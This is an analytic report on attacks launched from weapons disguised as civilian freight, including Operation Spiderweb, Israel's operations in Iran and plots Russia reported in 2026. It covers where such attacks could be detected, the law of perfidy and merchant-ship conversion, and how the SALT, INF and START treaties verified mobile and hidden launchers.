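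The videos suggest that human pilots were steering the drones. Weaver noticed that the drones flew at about 10 metres a second, although their frames could reach 40, and that one landed gently on a wing. A pilot would fly like that over a slow connection, because the drone keeps moving while the video and the steering corrections are delayed. If the video arrived half a second late, a drone flying at 40 metres a second would travel 20 metres before its pilot saw where it had been, while one flying at 10 would travel only five. Weaver concludes that an autopilot brought the drones to a planned point near the aircraft and that pilots then took over. He found no evidence for the claims of full autonomy made after the attack.

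Spiderweb is best described as a remotely piloted attack with autonomous navigation and possibly some terminal guidance. The drones' software could not have found a freight company, hired a driver or decided which bombers were worth attacking, and CEPA credits the result mainly to planning, creativity and deception.

Weaver also concluded that if the drones had needed no pilots, they could all have launched at once. Ukraine spaced out the launches, which gave the men in the video enough time to climb onto a truck. If twenty drones had left together, people on the ground would not have had time to do that, switch on a jammer or pick up a shotgun. Cutting the mobile network would not have helped either, because the drones would not have been using it.

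Without pilots, the planners could also have parked much further away. Weaver argues that they could have used small fixed-wing drones, which are hard to fly by hand over a slow link but use far less energy than quadcopters. He estimates their range at perhaps 50 kilometres. A guard force that searches everything within 10 kilometres of a base must cover about 314 square kilometres. Extending the search to 50 kilometres would increase the area 25 times, to about 7,850 square kilometres, probably including whole towns and motorways.

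Weaver predicts that the next such attack could be fully autonomous, basing this partly on his own prototypes. He runs a company that develops autonomous drones, so he knows the technology but also benefits if people consider it important. His prediction is plausible for parked bombers, which are large, distinctively shaped and stationary. Identifying a particular truck among other trucks would be much harder for the same software.

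### Israel's operations in Iran

Israel had already killed a man with a remotely operated weapon in a parked vehicle. On 27 November 2020, a machine gun in a pickup at the roadside opened fire on Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist whom Israel regarded as the head of Iran's nuclear weapons work, as he drove to his country house east of Tehran. In *The Scientist and the A.I.-Assisted, Remote-Control Killing Machine* (The New York Times, September 2021), Ronen Bergman and Farnaz Fassihi cite sources who said that a marksman fired the gun over a satellite link from more than 1,600 kilometres away.

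The software in that weapon only corrected the aim. It allowed for the car's speed, the shaking of the pickup as the gun fired, and a delay of about 1.6 seconds while the picture reached the marksman and his command returned. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 22 metres in that time. A person recognised Fakhrizadeh and decided to shoot. A commander in Iran's Revolutionary Guard said that the gun used artificial intelligence and had zoomed in on the victim's face, which gave a different impression. The gun would have been far closer to an autonomous weapon if software had identified the face and triggered the shot, but the reconstruction in The New York Times does not support that version. Its sources included Israeli and American officials, who had reasons to present the operation as controlled and precise.

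The explosives in the pickup were meant to destroy the gun. Instead, they threw it into the air, and it landed damaged but largely intact. Iranian investigators therefore had a weapon to examine, although officials and witnesses had at first described a team of gunmen at the scene.

Israel used the same idea on a larger scale when it attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, less than two weeks after Spiderweb. Israeli officials told journalists that Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, had smuggled guided missiles and explosive drones into Iran well beforehand. Some of the missiles were placed near air defence sites and others in vehicles. The drones took off from a base that agents had set up near Tehran and attacked ballistic missile launchers. Mossad released video of some of the strikes, which it seldom does.

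Mossad's missiles and drones struck air defences and missile launchers so that Israeli jets could follow and Iran would find it harder to shoot back. Spiderweb, by contrast, was complete once its drones had hit the bombers. Mossad's share of the damage is difficult to establish because the air force attacked the same kinds of target on the same night, and a photograph of a wrecked radar does not show which weapon hit it. Almost everything public about that share comes from Israeli officials describing the operation as a success.

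People also stayed closer to the weapons than in Ukraine's operation. Yossi Melman and Dan Raviv reported for ProPublica in August 2025 that about 70 agents, whom Mossad had recruited in Iran and neighbouring countries, carried out attacks from inside Iran. The public accounts do not show that any of the weapons selected targets autonomously, which is unnecessary for missiles aimed at an air defence battery whose position is already known.

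### The plots that Russia reported in 2026

Over a few days in July 2026, Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) said it had foiled several attacks. Its first announcement, on Friday 10 July, concerned an air base in the Rostov region, which borders Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times' *FSB Claims It Foiled Ukrainian Attacks on Military Air Bases* (2026). The following Monday, the FSB said it had also stopped attacks on the Shagol base near Chelyabinsk and the Ukrainka base in the Amur region, which Ukraine had also targeted in 2025.

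Most details of the Monday announcement come from *Рой наводили шведы* ("The Swedes guided the swarm", 2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta. According to the article, Ukraine sent 24 drones over the border by air, and two Russian citizens who did not know of each other drove them across the country in trailers of household goods, one carrying ten drones and the other 14. FSB officers followed both men from the start, watched through hidden cameras as they assembled the drones in rented garages, and arrested them when they had finished. The drones were to take off about five kilometres from each base, and pilots in Ukraine were to fly them, mainly over satellite terminals from the Swedish company Ovzon. If jamming cut the connection, the FSB said, the drones would use AI to find targets entered in advance.

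On Tuesday 14 July the FSB described a plot to attack a defence plant near Moscow, this time with 35 drones in a rented warehouse close to the target. It named a Ukrainian rapper, Kyivstoner, as the organiser, and he replied on Instagram that he was at home playing a video game. The Moscow Times' *FSB Accuses Ukrainian Rapper of Organizing Drone Attack on Defense Enterprise* (2026) reports that the drones allegedly travelled inside a commercial cargo through Slovakia, Poland and Belarus. Xinhua's *Russia thwarts planned drone attack on strategic facility near Moscow* (2026) reports that officers detained the main suspect after he activated the drones and contacted operators abroad, and killed a second man who opened fire.

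Reuters' *Russia says it caught Ukrainian agents preparing close range drone attack* (2026) reports that on 26 October the FSB announced the arrest of two men from the South Caucasus. The FSB accused them of collecting drones and explosives from two Russian regions, taking them to the Moscow region and activating them for pilots in Ukraine to fly. It said the targets were an electricity facility and a key component of Moscow's "missile defence system", which Reuters' text calls the air defence system. The difference could matter because Moscow has a separate system for stopping nuclear missiles, and Russia might treat an attack on that system as an attack on its nuclear forces. Reuters mentions no truck or container, so the case may have involved weapons placed in advance without a disguised launcher.

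These accounts all come from the FSB, the security service of one side in the war, so their appearance in several outlets does not corroborate them. Reuters and The Moscow Times took the air base story from TASS, Russia's state news agency, which took it from the FSB. Xinhua, China's state agency, also relied on the FSB for the Moscow plot, and Rossiyskaya Gazeta got its additional details from the FSB's press office. Reuters reported no immediate comment from Ukraine on the October case.

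The strongest outside support for the accusations is that Ukraine had done the same thing in its 2025 Spiderweb attack and boasted about it. Reuters noted that the July plot resembled that attack. The precedent makes the accusations believable in general, but anyone inventing a plot would also have copied Spiderweb. The FSB had a motive to invent one, since stopping a second Spiderweb would help make up for missing the first.

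The FSB's pictures are somewhat better evidence. They show communications equipment, parcels caught in trees and men assembling drones in garages, which would take some effort to stage, but they cannot show who sent the equipment or what the men meant to attack. For that, Rossiyskaya Gazeta relies on the FSB's word and on what the two prisoners said in custody, where people have strong reasons to say what their captors want. The newspaper's claim that the equipment's quality proves Western intelligence services took part is weak, because foreign-made parts can reach Ukraine through ordinary purchases and military aid.

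Some of the claims are specific enough for outsiders to test. Ovzon could identify the buyer of the satellite terminal from its serial number. A cargo that crossed Slovakia and Poland would have left customs records in two countries that are not allies of Russia. If those records matched the FSB's account, the case would be much stronger. The drones may be less useful as evidence. Xinhua reported that the FSB's operation destroyed all 35 drones in the Moscow region, so independent experts could not examine them intact even if Russia agreed.

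The claim about an autonomous fallback deserves the same caution. It closely matches what the SBU said about its own drones in 2025, so it is technically credible. But the FSB has released no test of the software, and a drone that can recognise a bomber in principle may not do so reliably at an unfamiliar airfield. If the claim is accurate, these drones would have done more autonomously than anyone has shown the Spiderweb drones did, because "find" implies a search. Whether they would then have selected targets themselves depends on whether the planners had entered the parking place of one aircraft or the general appearance of a bomber.

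### Where someone could have discovered the attacks

In each of these cases, the attackers replaced a long flight with a long road journey. A truck, trailer or pickup that nobody had a reason to stop carried the weapons across most of the distance that air defences would normally have watched. In every case where the controls have been described, a person was also meant to direct the weapon over a communications link. Both the journey and the link gave the defender a chance to stop the attack.

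The earliest known chance to detect Spiderweb was at customs, but officials there took bribes and helped to bring the shipments in. Another was the freight company in Chelyabinsk. It was new and presumably had an owner, an address and a bank account to check, although thousands of honest firms look the same on paper. The drivers knew that someone wanted them at odd places at exact times, and during the lost month several people in Russia were waiting for a job that was repeatedly postponed. The last chance came when trucks stood near air bases with no delivery to make, but a suspicious guard would then have had only minutes to act.

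Searching the freight was the least promising option. Russian ports alone handle the equivalent of more than six million 20-foot containers a year, and Weaver thinks a quick look inside would not have revealed the drones. After the attack, Russian police inspected trucks, reportedly causing huge traffic jams.

Suppose one truck goes to each of five bases, each truck passes three checks on the way, and each check has a 2 per cent chance of finding the weapons. The chance that at least one of the 15 checks succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26 per cent. Informants inside a quarter of such operations would expose about the same share of them. An informant could also report the plan months before the launch, while a roadside check might find the first truck only after the other four had arrived.

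The FSB's account of July suggests that informants and surveillance worked better than searches. The FSB says it knew about the air base drones before they arrived in Russia, and Xinhua reports that intelligence also led officers to the warehouse near Moscow. Neither account attributes the discoveries to customs officers or traffic police. The FSB has reason to claim that it knew everything from the beginning, but it is plausible that intelligence led to the discoveries. The operations needed people to collect the drones, rent a garage or warehouse and stay in contact with someone abroad, and any of them could talk, make a mistake or attract attention.

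Iran had warnings too. After Fakhrizadeh's death, the head of its national security council said that the intelligence services had known of a plot and its likely location. The pickup was parked beside a road that Fakhrizadeh was known to use, and a security team that checked parked vehicles ahead of him might have found it. In June 2025, within days of the first strikes, Iranian police announced that they had found a workshop near Tehran with explosives and drone parts. A search a month earlier could just as well have found such a workshop and exposed part of the plan, but Iran began to search seriously only after the attack, when it knew what to look for.

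## Whether disguising a launcher as freight is lawful

Hiding a launcher in a freight container is not in itself a war crime. The lawfulness of an attack from such a container depends on whether an armed conflict existed, where the attacker launched from, what the disguise led the enemy to believe and whether anyone was hurt. At sea, the ship's status also matters, which makes the rules stricter for ships than for trucks.

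### Armed conflict and the place of launch

The law on wartime deception applies only in an armed conflict. Under the Newport Manual, a US Naval War College guide to naval law, an armed conflict exists as soon as one state uses even minimal armed force against another (James Kraska, *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual*, Lieber Institute, 2025). A surprise launch that opens a war is therefore already subject to the rules on deception. It is unsettled whether the whole law of naval warfare, including the rules on neutrality, applies from the same moment.

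Hiding a launcher in peacetime does not breach those rules, although it may break others. Carrying weapons through another state's territorial sea without consent would usually violate that state's customs laws, according to the Lieber Institute's *Imposing a Maritime Quarantine to Enforce the Houthi Arms Embargo*. On the high seas, foreign navies can do little about a hidden launcher. Tremmel (2026), in *Containing the Threat of Containerized Missiles*, lists the few grounds for boarding a foreign ship by force in peacetime, such as piracy or statelessness, and hidden missiles are not among them. Killings outside armed conflict fall under human rights law and ordinary criminal law. If Israel and Iran were not in an armed conflict in November 2020, the law of perfidy did not apply to the gun in a parked pickup that killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh.

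Once a conflict exists, the parties may fight on their own territory, on each other's and on the high seas. Ukraine was therefore free to launch from inside Russia. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), an expert restatement and not a treaty, forbids attacks in neutral waters. It defines a neutral state as any state that is not a party to the conflict. A ship that fires from a neutral port at a target hundreds of kilometres away is using the port as a base of operations, which the manual also forbids.

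The neutral state must watch its waters as far as its means allow and stop any violation. If it fails, the opposing belligerent must notify it and allow a reasonable time to act. The opposing belligerent may use force there only if the violation continues, poses a serious and immediate threat and leaves no feasible alternative, and the force must be limited to what is strictly necessary. This procedure works for a ship that other states have identified, but nobody has a reason to send a notice about a hidden launcher until it fires, and by then a notice may be useless.

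On land, the 1907 Hague rules forbid warring states to move convoys of munitions across neutral territory. If Ukraine sent drones through Slovakia and Poland in 2026, as Russia's FSB alleges, the shipment may have raised this issue long before any launch. The Newport Manual accepts force against an armed group that attacks from a third country if that country is unwilling or unable to stop the group, and Kraska cites several governments' support for strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. Other lawyers dispute this doctrine.

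### How a ruse becomes perfidy

Armies may lawfully deceive each other with ruses such as camouflage, false radio messages and dummy weapons. William Biggerstaff, in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2022), gives the example of wooden rocket launchers that Ukraine built to draw Russian cruise missiles. Perfidy, by contrast, deters attack by persuading the enemy that the law forbids it.

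Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, bans killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. An investigator has to establish four things:

1. The attacker led the enemy to believe that someone or something had legal protection, for example by posing as a civilian.
2. The attacker meant to betray that belief.
3. An adversary was killed, injured or captured.
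4. The betrayal caused that result. Surprise alone is not enough.

Article 37, read strictly, requires a result, so it does not cover a perfidious attack that misses. Biggerstaff thinks the 1907 Hague Regulations do prohibit attempts, but the words he quotes, "kill or wound treacherously", mention only results. *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023) argues for making the attempt an offence. Whether attempts are prohibited matters to a captured attacker, because a state may try prisoners of war for perfidy but not for violence that complied with the law of war.

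Russia, Ukraine and China are parties to the protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran are not, but customary law also forbids them to kill or wound by perfidy. The United States denies that the customary ban extends to capture. Separate rules protect the red cross and similar emblems, and misusing an emblem breaks them even if there are no casualties. Carrying drones in a truck under a false red cross would therefore be unlawful even if the drones never took off.

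### Drones in a civilian truck

Parked bombers are lawful targets. If drones launched from a civilian truck destroy them without hurting anyone, Article 37 does not apply, because no adversary has been killed, injured or captured. Ukraine planned Operation Spiderweb this way, assigning its pilots aircraft as targets. The question would be harder if a mechanic had died inside one of the bombers, because it is unclear from the text whether Article 37 covers a death that planners foresaw but did not seek.

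Robert Lawless goes further in the Lieber Institute's *Operation Spider Web and Instrumentalizing Civilian Objects* (2025), arguing that the law largely tolerates the military use of civilian objects. If soldiers drive a civilian van into battle, it becomes a military objective, but they do not violate the rules on targeting by using it. An army may not use civilians as shields, but no equivalent rule exists for trucks. The Pentagon's law of war manual explicitly states that a party may convert a civilian object to military use.

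That is good evidence of what the United States believes, although Lawless points out that the manual cites no legal authority for the statement. The Canadian and New Zealand manuals he quotes are weaker support. They cover when soldiers may attack a building or vehicle that the enemy is using, which does not necessarily mean the enemy was entitled to use it. Lawless also leaves open whether some uses of civilian objects are perfidious.

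Suppose the same truck releases its drones at a barracks and kills several soldiers. Those deaths are a result that Article 37 requires. The Pentagon's manual, as MyBaseGuide quotes it, lists "feigning civilian status and then attacking" as an example of perfidy. Jackson's *Perfidy in Non-International Armed Conflicts* ranks using civilian status to kill treacherously among the most serious violations. The case against the attacker is that guards let the truck park near the barracks because they took it for civilian traffic, which they must not attack.

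A defence lawyer would answer that the drones killed the soldiers, not the truck, and that the soldiers died because they were surprised by drones that were openly weapons once in the air. This argument is strongest if the truck was several kilometres away on a public road and no guard had to decide whether to fire at it, and much weaker if a sentry waved the truck through a gate. An investigator should therefore find out who saw the truck and what they did because it looked civilian.

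A recent American case raises similar questions. Zagaris (2026), in *Did the U.S. Plane Resembling a Civilian Plane Used in Boat Strike*, cites a New York Times report that the United States used an aircraft painted to look civilian in a strike on a boat on 2 September 2025, killing eleven people. Even if the paint deceived the people on board, its use could be perfidy only if they were in an armed conflict with the United States.

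The legal position of the people involved is a separate question from whether the truck is lawful. Protocol I requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while preparing an attack, so agents who assemble drones in civilian clothes risk trial as spies or saboteurs if the enemy catches them. Drivers who don't know what they are carrying remain civilians. Lawless raises the possibility that Ukraine used them as human shields but does not pursue it. To prove this, an investigator would need evidence that the planners wanted the drivers' presence to deter an attack on the trucks, not only that they needed someone to drive.

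### Missiles on a merchant ship

A merchant ship that fires missiles breaks the law even if they hit an empty runway, because only warships and military aircraft may carry out attacks at sea, as Pedrozo (2021) explains in *China's Container Missile Deployments Could Violate the Law of Naval Warfare*. By contrast, a truck attack on parked aircraft can fall outside Article 37.

A state can make the ship lawful by converting it into a warship under Hague Convention VII of 1907. The state whose flag the ship flies must control it directly, a commissioned officer must command it, and the crew must be under military discipline. The ship must carry the outward marks of that state's warships and obey the laws of war, and the state must add it to its public list of warships as soon as possible. lagen.nu's *Hague Convention (VII) on Conversion of Merchant Ships, 1907* traces the treaty to Prussia's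 attempt in 1870 to form a volunteer navy from private ships, which looked to some like the privateering that states had banned in 1856. Britain still drew some guidance from the rules when it requisitioned the liner *Queen Elizabeth 2* for the Falklands War, according to Chadwick's *Merchant Ship ‘Conversion’ in Warfare*.

Iran's *Shahid Mahdavi* comes close to meeting these conditions, with its naval paint and its public entry into the Guard Corps' fleet. Photographs of China's *Zhong Da 79* do not show who commands it or whether China has listed it as a warship, so they cannot settle its status. Asia Times reports an American proposal to turn surplus merchant ships into missile platforms for $130–140 million each, and these would be lawful if the navy commissioned, marked and crewed them. However, the enemy may attack a converted ship on sight, and the San Remo Manual normally limits a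 warship's stay in neutral waters to 24 hours, whereas a merchant ship can wait in port for its cargo.

Lawyers disagree about when disguising a launcher as freight becomes perfidy. Kraska and Logan (2025), in *Get Ready for the New Rules of War in the Indo-Pacific*, say that a state either converts the ship into a warship or commits perfidy by secretly placing missiles on it. Clarke, in *The Club-K Anti-Ship Missile System*, which won a student prize in 2011, argues that it becomes perfidy only when the crew uses the disguise to attack. Clarke's reading fits Article 37 better, because loading the container does not kill, injure or capture anyone. Under both readings, a missile attack on an enemy warship from a disguised ship is perfidy. Pedrozo (2025), in *Pete Pedrozo on "The Law and Containerized Missile and Rocket Launch Systems"*, also thinks such an attack "would likely constitute perfidy".

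It is harder to say how late the crew may drop the disguise. By custom, a warship could fly a false flag and look like a merchant ship as long as it raised its own flag before opening fire. In the two world wars, British decoys called Q-ships lured German submarines to the surface, uncovered their guns, raised the naval flag and fired. The best argument for the old rule is that navies relied on it for centuries and Protocol I preserved existing law on false flags at sea.

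Clarke replies that Q-ships are a poor precedent. Germany was already attacking British merchant ships, so looking civilian gave Q-ships no protection to abuse, and Britain justified them as a reprisal. On this view, a crew must drop the ship's disguise before it starts preparing an attack. Pedrozo reports that most experts now reject the Q-ship method. Deceptive lighting is also disputed. The US Navy's handbook lists it as a lawful ruse, while a commentator quoted by Lee (2022) calls an attack under such lights perfidy.

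Missile range makes the old custom of raising the true flag before attacking almost meaningless, because a sailor 200 kilometres away cannot see a flag raised a minute before launch. No treaty specifies whether the ship must also broadcast its identity by radio, although without a broadcast the enemy would not know the flag had changed.

### When a navy may attack an armed merchant ship

Enemy merchant ships are normally civilian objects, although a navy may stop, search and capture them. Under the 1936 London Protocol, a navy must get passengers and crew to safety before sinking one. The rule does not apply to ships that refuse to stop, sail with enemy warships, help enemy intelligence or carry more weapons than they need to defend themselves against threats such as pirates. Kraska and Logan conclude that a single cruise missile that endangers the enemy makes the whole container ship a target.

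On one view, once a ship carrying a hidden missile is a lawful target, its civilian crew do not count when a commander weighs civilian deaths against military advantage, even if they know nothing about the missile. If the ship has 25 civilian crew and a boat carrying three civilians is alongside, the commander counts only the three on the boat. *Distinction, Proportionality, and Precautions in Attacks at Sea* (Kraska, 2025) defends this rule on the grounds that naval forces fight with ships and aircraft, so the law classifies the vessel rather than the individuals on board. The San Remo Manual's definition of collateral casualties contains no such exception for civilians on board, which gives a cautious commander reason to count all 28.

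More troublingly, Pedrozo's 2021 article claims that all Chinese-flagged container ships would be lawful targets because nobody could tell which were armed. He counts 507 container ships operated by COSCO, China's state-owned shipping company. If ten of them carried launchers, a commander who sank one at random would have a 98 per cent chance of sinking an unarmed ship. The San Remo Manual requires attackers to do everything feasible to limit attacks to military objectives. The US Navy's handbook, as Kraska and Logan quote it, requires reason to believe that a ship's weapons are for offensive use. Uncertainty about which ships in a fleet are armed meets neither standard, though it does justify searching ships, capturing them or asking neutral ports to hold them.

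### The danger to ordinary trucks and ships

The main argument against tolerating disguise is that frightened commanders will behave as Pedrozo's claim predicts, even if the claim is wrong in law. Clarke argues that once a navy has lost a ship to a false merchant vessel, it will treat real merchant vessels as threats and draw wide zones in which it fires first. He cites attacks on neutral shipping during the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s. Merchant ships carry about 80 per cent of world trade, according to the ICRC's *Waging warfare at sea* (2026), and their crews have long suffered the worst of naval wars. The Cipher Brief's *This is what happens when the basic rules of war are ignored* applies the same reasoning to land, where fighters who pose as civilians weaken the protection of real civilians.

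The reply is that armies have always hidden among ordinary things, and that the law deals with this by regulating the attacker. A soldier who suspects a truck must still check it before attacking. A ban on every military use of civilian-looking vehicles would also stop armies from borrowing vans or moving supplies by commercial lorry. Russia's reaction to Spiderweb gives this reply some support, since the reported result was truck inspections and traffic jams rather than attacks on trucks.

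Russia, however, was searching its own roads, where police could stop a lorry and look inside. A warship's crew facing an unknown vessel may have only minutes to decide and no safe way to board it. The objection is therefore much stronger at sea, where warships already have a duty to carry markings for this reason. On land, it is a better argument for a new rule than for reading one into Article 37, whose drafters chose to prohibit perfidy only when someone is killed, injured or captured as a result.

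Existing law leaves much to states' discretion. No rule requires a container launcher to look different from freight or forbids a state from stationing one on a consenting ally's soil. Hague VII does not say where a state may convert a merchant ship into a warship, so its text does not prevent conversion on the high seas. Manufacturers also face little legal risk. Clarke contrasts the Club-K with mines disguised as harmless objects, which are unlawful in themselves. A container launcher has lawful uses, so prosecutors would have to prove that its maker knew the buyer intended a crime.

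### Weapons that wait or choose targets themselves

Autonomy does not change the test for perfidy, because the people who disguised and armed the launcher are responsible for the deceit. It also has little effect on a ship's legal status. The Newport Manual accepts that an autonomous vessel can be a warship if its commander and crew are on another ship or ashore, although it treats expendable explosive sea drones as weapons.

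The duty to take precautions is difficult to meet when a launcher waits days before firing. Planners must do what is feasible to check that the target is military, and must cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that civilian harm would be excessive. Protocol I sets similar duties on land. Spiderweb's pilots received their targets on the morning of the attack, so their information was recent. If a launcher waits ten days before firing, the last check of its target may be ten days old. If there is a 5 per cent chance each day that something important changes, such as aid workers moving into a building, the chance of a change over ten days is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

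An operator can check the target again before launch and cancel the attack only if the launcher has a working link. The owner of a launcher without one might argue that cancelling was not feasible by then, but the San Remo Manual also requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapon, and the owner chose to leave out the link. The owner would have a better defence if the weapon could attack only a target unlikely to change, such as a bomber at a military airfield, or if it switched itself off after a few hours. A launcher programmed to wait indefinitely and then attack any truck of a certain shape would be very hard to defend.

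## How earlier treaties counted mobile and hidden launchers

The laws of war do not require a launcher to look different from freight, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted requirements of that kind in their nuclear arms treaties. Their negotiators found a workable way to count the trucks and trains that carried missiles away from their bases, but never found one for cruise missiles at sea, which were small enough to fit on almost any warship. Where the treaties worked, inspectors hardly ever had to pick a launcher out of civilian traffic, because the rules restricted where each launcher could be.

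### SALT II and observable differences

SALT II, signed in June 1979, limited long-range missile launchers and bombers without inspections. Each side counted with its own satellites and other sensors and promised not to interfere with the other's. Article XV, reproduced in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, also forbade deliberate concealment that impeded this counting. Neither side had to change how it already built or overhauled its weapons, but a separate understanding banned shelters over missile silos that impeded verification. Under these rules, hiding a launcher covered by the treaty in a fake freight container would have been a violation, though satellites alone could hardly have proved it.

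SALT II also exempted an aircraft of a bomber type from its limit only if the aircraft had a "functionally related observable difference", a visible feature showing that it could not do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev tankers of the same basic type as one of its bombers, and the treaty gave it six months to give them such a difference.

Under the treaty, an unarmed, pilotless aircraft did not count as a cruise missile if its external design distinguished it from one, and neither side could convert either type into the other. That distinction worked for large aircraft built in a few recognisable types, but a small quadcopter looks much the same whether it carries a camera or an explosive charge.

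Another rule covered launchers that looked alike. Once a country had tested one launcher with an intercontinental missile, every launcher of that type counted, except those used for tests and training, so nobody had to look inside each one. This rule would not work for disguised containers. If the type were defined by outward appearance, it would include millions of ordinary freight containers, and defining it by internal fittings would mean opening containers to check.

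SALT II also banned ballistic missiles with ranges over 600 kilometres on any vessel except a submarine, and START I repeated the ban in 1991. Neither treaty bound Iran, but whether the missiles it launched from the *Shahid Mahdavi* would have broken this rule depends on which estimate of their range is right. RUSI's estimate is within the limit, while AFP's much higher estimate exceeds it.

The US Senate never approved SALT II, so it did not enter into force, although both governments broadly observed it for some years.

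### The INF Treaty and the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whatever warhead they carried. The two countries had three years to destroy them. Amy Woolf, who wrote the chapter on mobile missiles in Podvig's volume, explains that the total ban made verification simpler. After the three years, any banned missile found in either country would prove a violation, so nobody had to check whether the number of missiles exceeded a limit.

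Each side first listed its missiles, launchers and bases, with dimensions and boundaries. According to the treaty text published by the Reagan Library (1987), a missile could be in transit between listed sites for no more than 25 days. Within 48 hours after the journey, the owner had to report the route, the means of transport and a position for at least every fourth day. This report came too late to follow the missile live, but an analyst could compare it with satellite pictures already taken, which might contradict a false entry.

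The hardest problem was a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. The Soviet Union could keep building the long-range SS-25, so inspectors had to be sure that nobody was sneaking a banned SS-20 out inside a slightly larger SS-25 (The Moscow Times, 2012). The treaty therefore let American inspectors watch the gate of the assembly plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, for up to 13 years. Soviet inspectors watched a former missile plant at Magna, Utah.

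The check at the gate worked as follows:

1. The plant sent everything large enough to hold an SS-20 or its longest stage through one gate, with one road and one railway line. Sensors covered up to two other exits.
2. Its staff declared each shipment that was large and heavy enough before it reached the gate.
3. Inspectors weighed and measured vehicles, and let those that were too small or too light go.
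4. If a large vehicle supposedly held no missile, they could look inside. If it held a permitted missile, they could make an image of the contents without opening the canister.
5. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened and measure the missile in it.

Inspection rights depended mostly on size. A delivery van could leave Votkinsk without further inspection because an SS-20 would not fit in it, so a van full of attack drones would have passed just as easily. At missile bases, inspectors could also look inside a container, vehicle or building only if it was big enough to hold a banned item. If it was smaller, they could only measure it from the outside.

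The treaty also required each country to help the other check its launchers by satellite. Within six hours of a request, a country had to open the roofs of all the launcher shelters at one base, drive the launchers out and leave them in the open until 12 hours after the request. Each side could make six requests a year. The measure applied to bases for road-mobile missiles with ranges over 5,500 kilometres, such as the SS-25, which the treaty allowed but among which someone might have hidden a banned SS-20. It lasted three years at most.

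Inspectors could not visit undeclared sites, so the United States would have had to rely on satellites or spies to find any missiles the Soviet Union had hidden in a warehouse. Woolf argues that the treaty still made cheating difficult, because hidden missiles could not use the old bases, crews could not test them in flight, and their special support equipment was gone. Under those conditions, a large ballistic missile loses much of its military value, but a drone that needs only a charged battery and a practised pilot loses very little.

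The treaty would have banned some current container launchers. It covered any "mobile land-based transporter-erector-launcher mechanism", so the United States could not have fielded the Mk 70 on a tractor-trailer with Tomahawk cruise missiles. It defined a cruise missile as an uncrewed weapon that flies mostly by aerodynamic lift. That definition would also fit a winged, long-range one-way attack drone such as the Shahed, but not the short-range quadcopters used in Operation Spiderweb.

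Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the verification systems of the INF Treaty, START I or New START, and reports that they detected the few known attempts at serious violations. A violation that nobody detected would not appear in this record. Detection also did not keep the INF Treaty in force. The United States accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, which Russia said complied, and announced its withdrawal in 2019. Podvig thinks the two sides could have resolved the dispute if the treaty had included a way to verify a cruise missile's range. The treaty provided for only 13 years of inspections, which had ended long before the dispute.

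### START I and missiles on the road

START I, signed in July 1991, allowed mobile long-range missiles but limited their number, so finding one did not by itself prove a violation. Each side had to know how many the other had, and to be sure that no hidden missile was mixed in with the declared ones while those were away from base.

Article VI of the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty* required road-mobile launchers to be based in restricted areas of no more than five square kilometres, with at most ten launchers in each. These lay inside deployment areas of up to 125,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of England, where the launchers could move for training. At the maximum sizes, a satellite search for launchers at their base therefore had to cover only 1/25,000 of the area in which they might travel.

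Each mobile missile carried a serial number. When its location or status changed, the owner sent a notification with this number, and the U.S. Department of State's *Notification Protocol* also required the coordinates of the sites involved. Inspectors could then visit a base at short notice and compare the numbers they found with those reported. An extra missile would have had no number, or one reported for another site.

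Up to seven times a year, either side could also ask the other to display launchers in the open. A request for road-mobile launchers could cover at most a tenth of those the other side had deployed, so seven such requests would have shown at most 70 per cent of them in a year. A side that cheated had to expect that any of its bases might be chosen next, even though the treaty was not designed to reveal every launcher at once.

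These rules left gaps. Woolf recounts that the map of one facility omitted a road between two of its parts, so moving a missile along it without notice was technically a violation. The two sides redrew the map. More seriously, the treaty let Russia send mobile missiles out of a base in the first hour after the Americans announced an inspection. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side in the New START negotiations, recalls many frustrated exchanges about this. A truck carrying a freight container can cover 80 kilometres in an hour. Inspectors who found it gone would have to search a circle of about 20,000 square kilometres for a truck that looked like others on the road, unlike a missile launcher with a dozen or more wheels.

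### The Soviet missile train

The Soviet Union's rail-mobile SS-24 missile is the closest precedent for a launcher disguised as freight. Each train usually carried three missiles, in cars that resembled refrigerated goods wagons. The trains ran on the same tracks as civilian ones and would have been very difficult to pick out.

START I restricted where missile trains could be based but did not require them to look different from other trains. Each side could have at most seven rail garrisons, each with no more than two entrances and no track inside more than 20 kilometres from an entrance. A garrison could have up to five parking sites, one for each declared train. All trains carrying the same type of missile had to have the same arrangement of cars, though some variations were allowed during travel. On request, the owner had to pull trains out of their sheds and leave them in the open for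 satellites to photograph.

The treaty barred a country from keeping railway cars at a garrison it had closed unless their length, width or height visibly distinguished them from missile cars. Negotiators could hardly impose such a rule on a whole railway, but it was practical at a few sites where missile trains had once parked.

Suppose a country declared 12 trains, divided equally among three garrisons. Half the launchers could be out on routine movements, so six trains might be anywhere on the rail network, where nobody could reliably spot them. One request for a display could cover at most two parking sites per garrison, or six in all. No single display could therefore rule out a thirteenth train. But the treaty made an extra train hard to keep, because it would need a place to park, three missiles that had left the factory uncounted, and crews and maintenance that did not show up at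 any declared site.

START I's rules for missile trains are a limited precedent because the provisions for trains travelling among civilian traffic were used very little. In October 1991, before the treaty entered into force, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the trains would stay at their bases, so the rules were mostly used to count them there. Russia withdrew the trains from service in the early 2000s.

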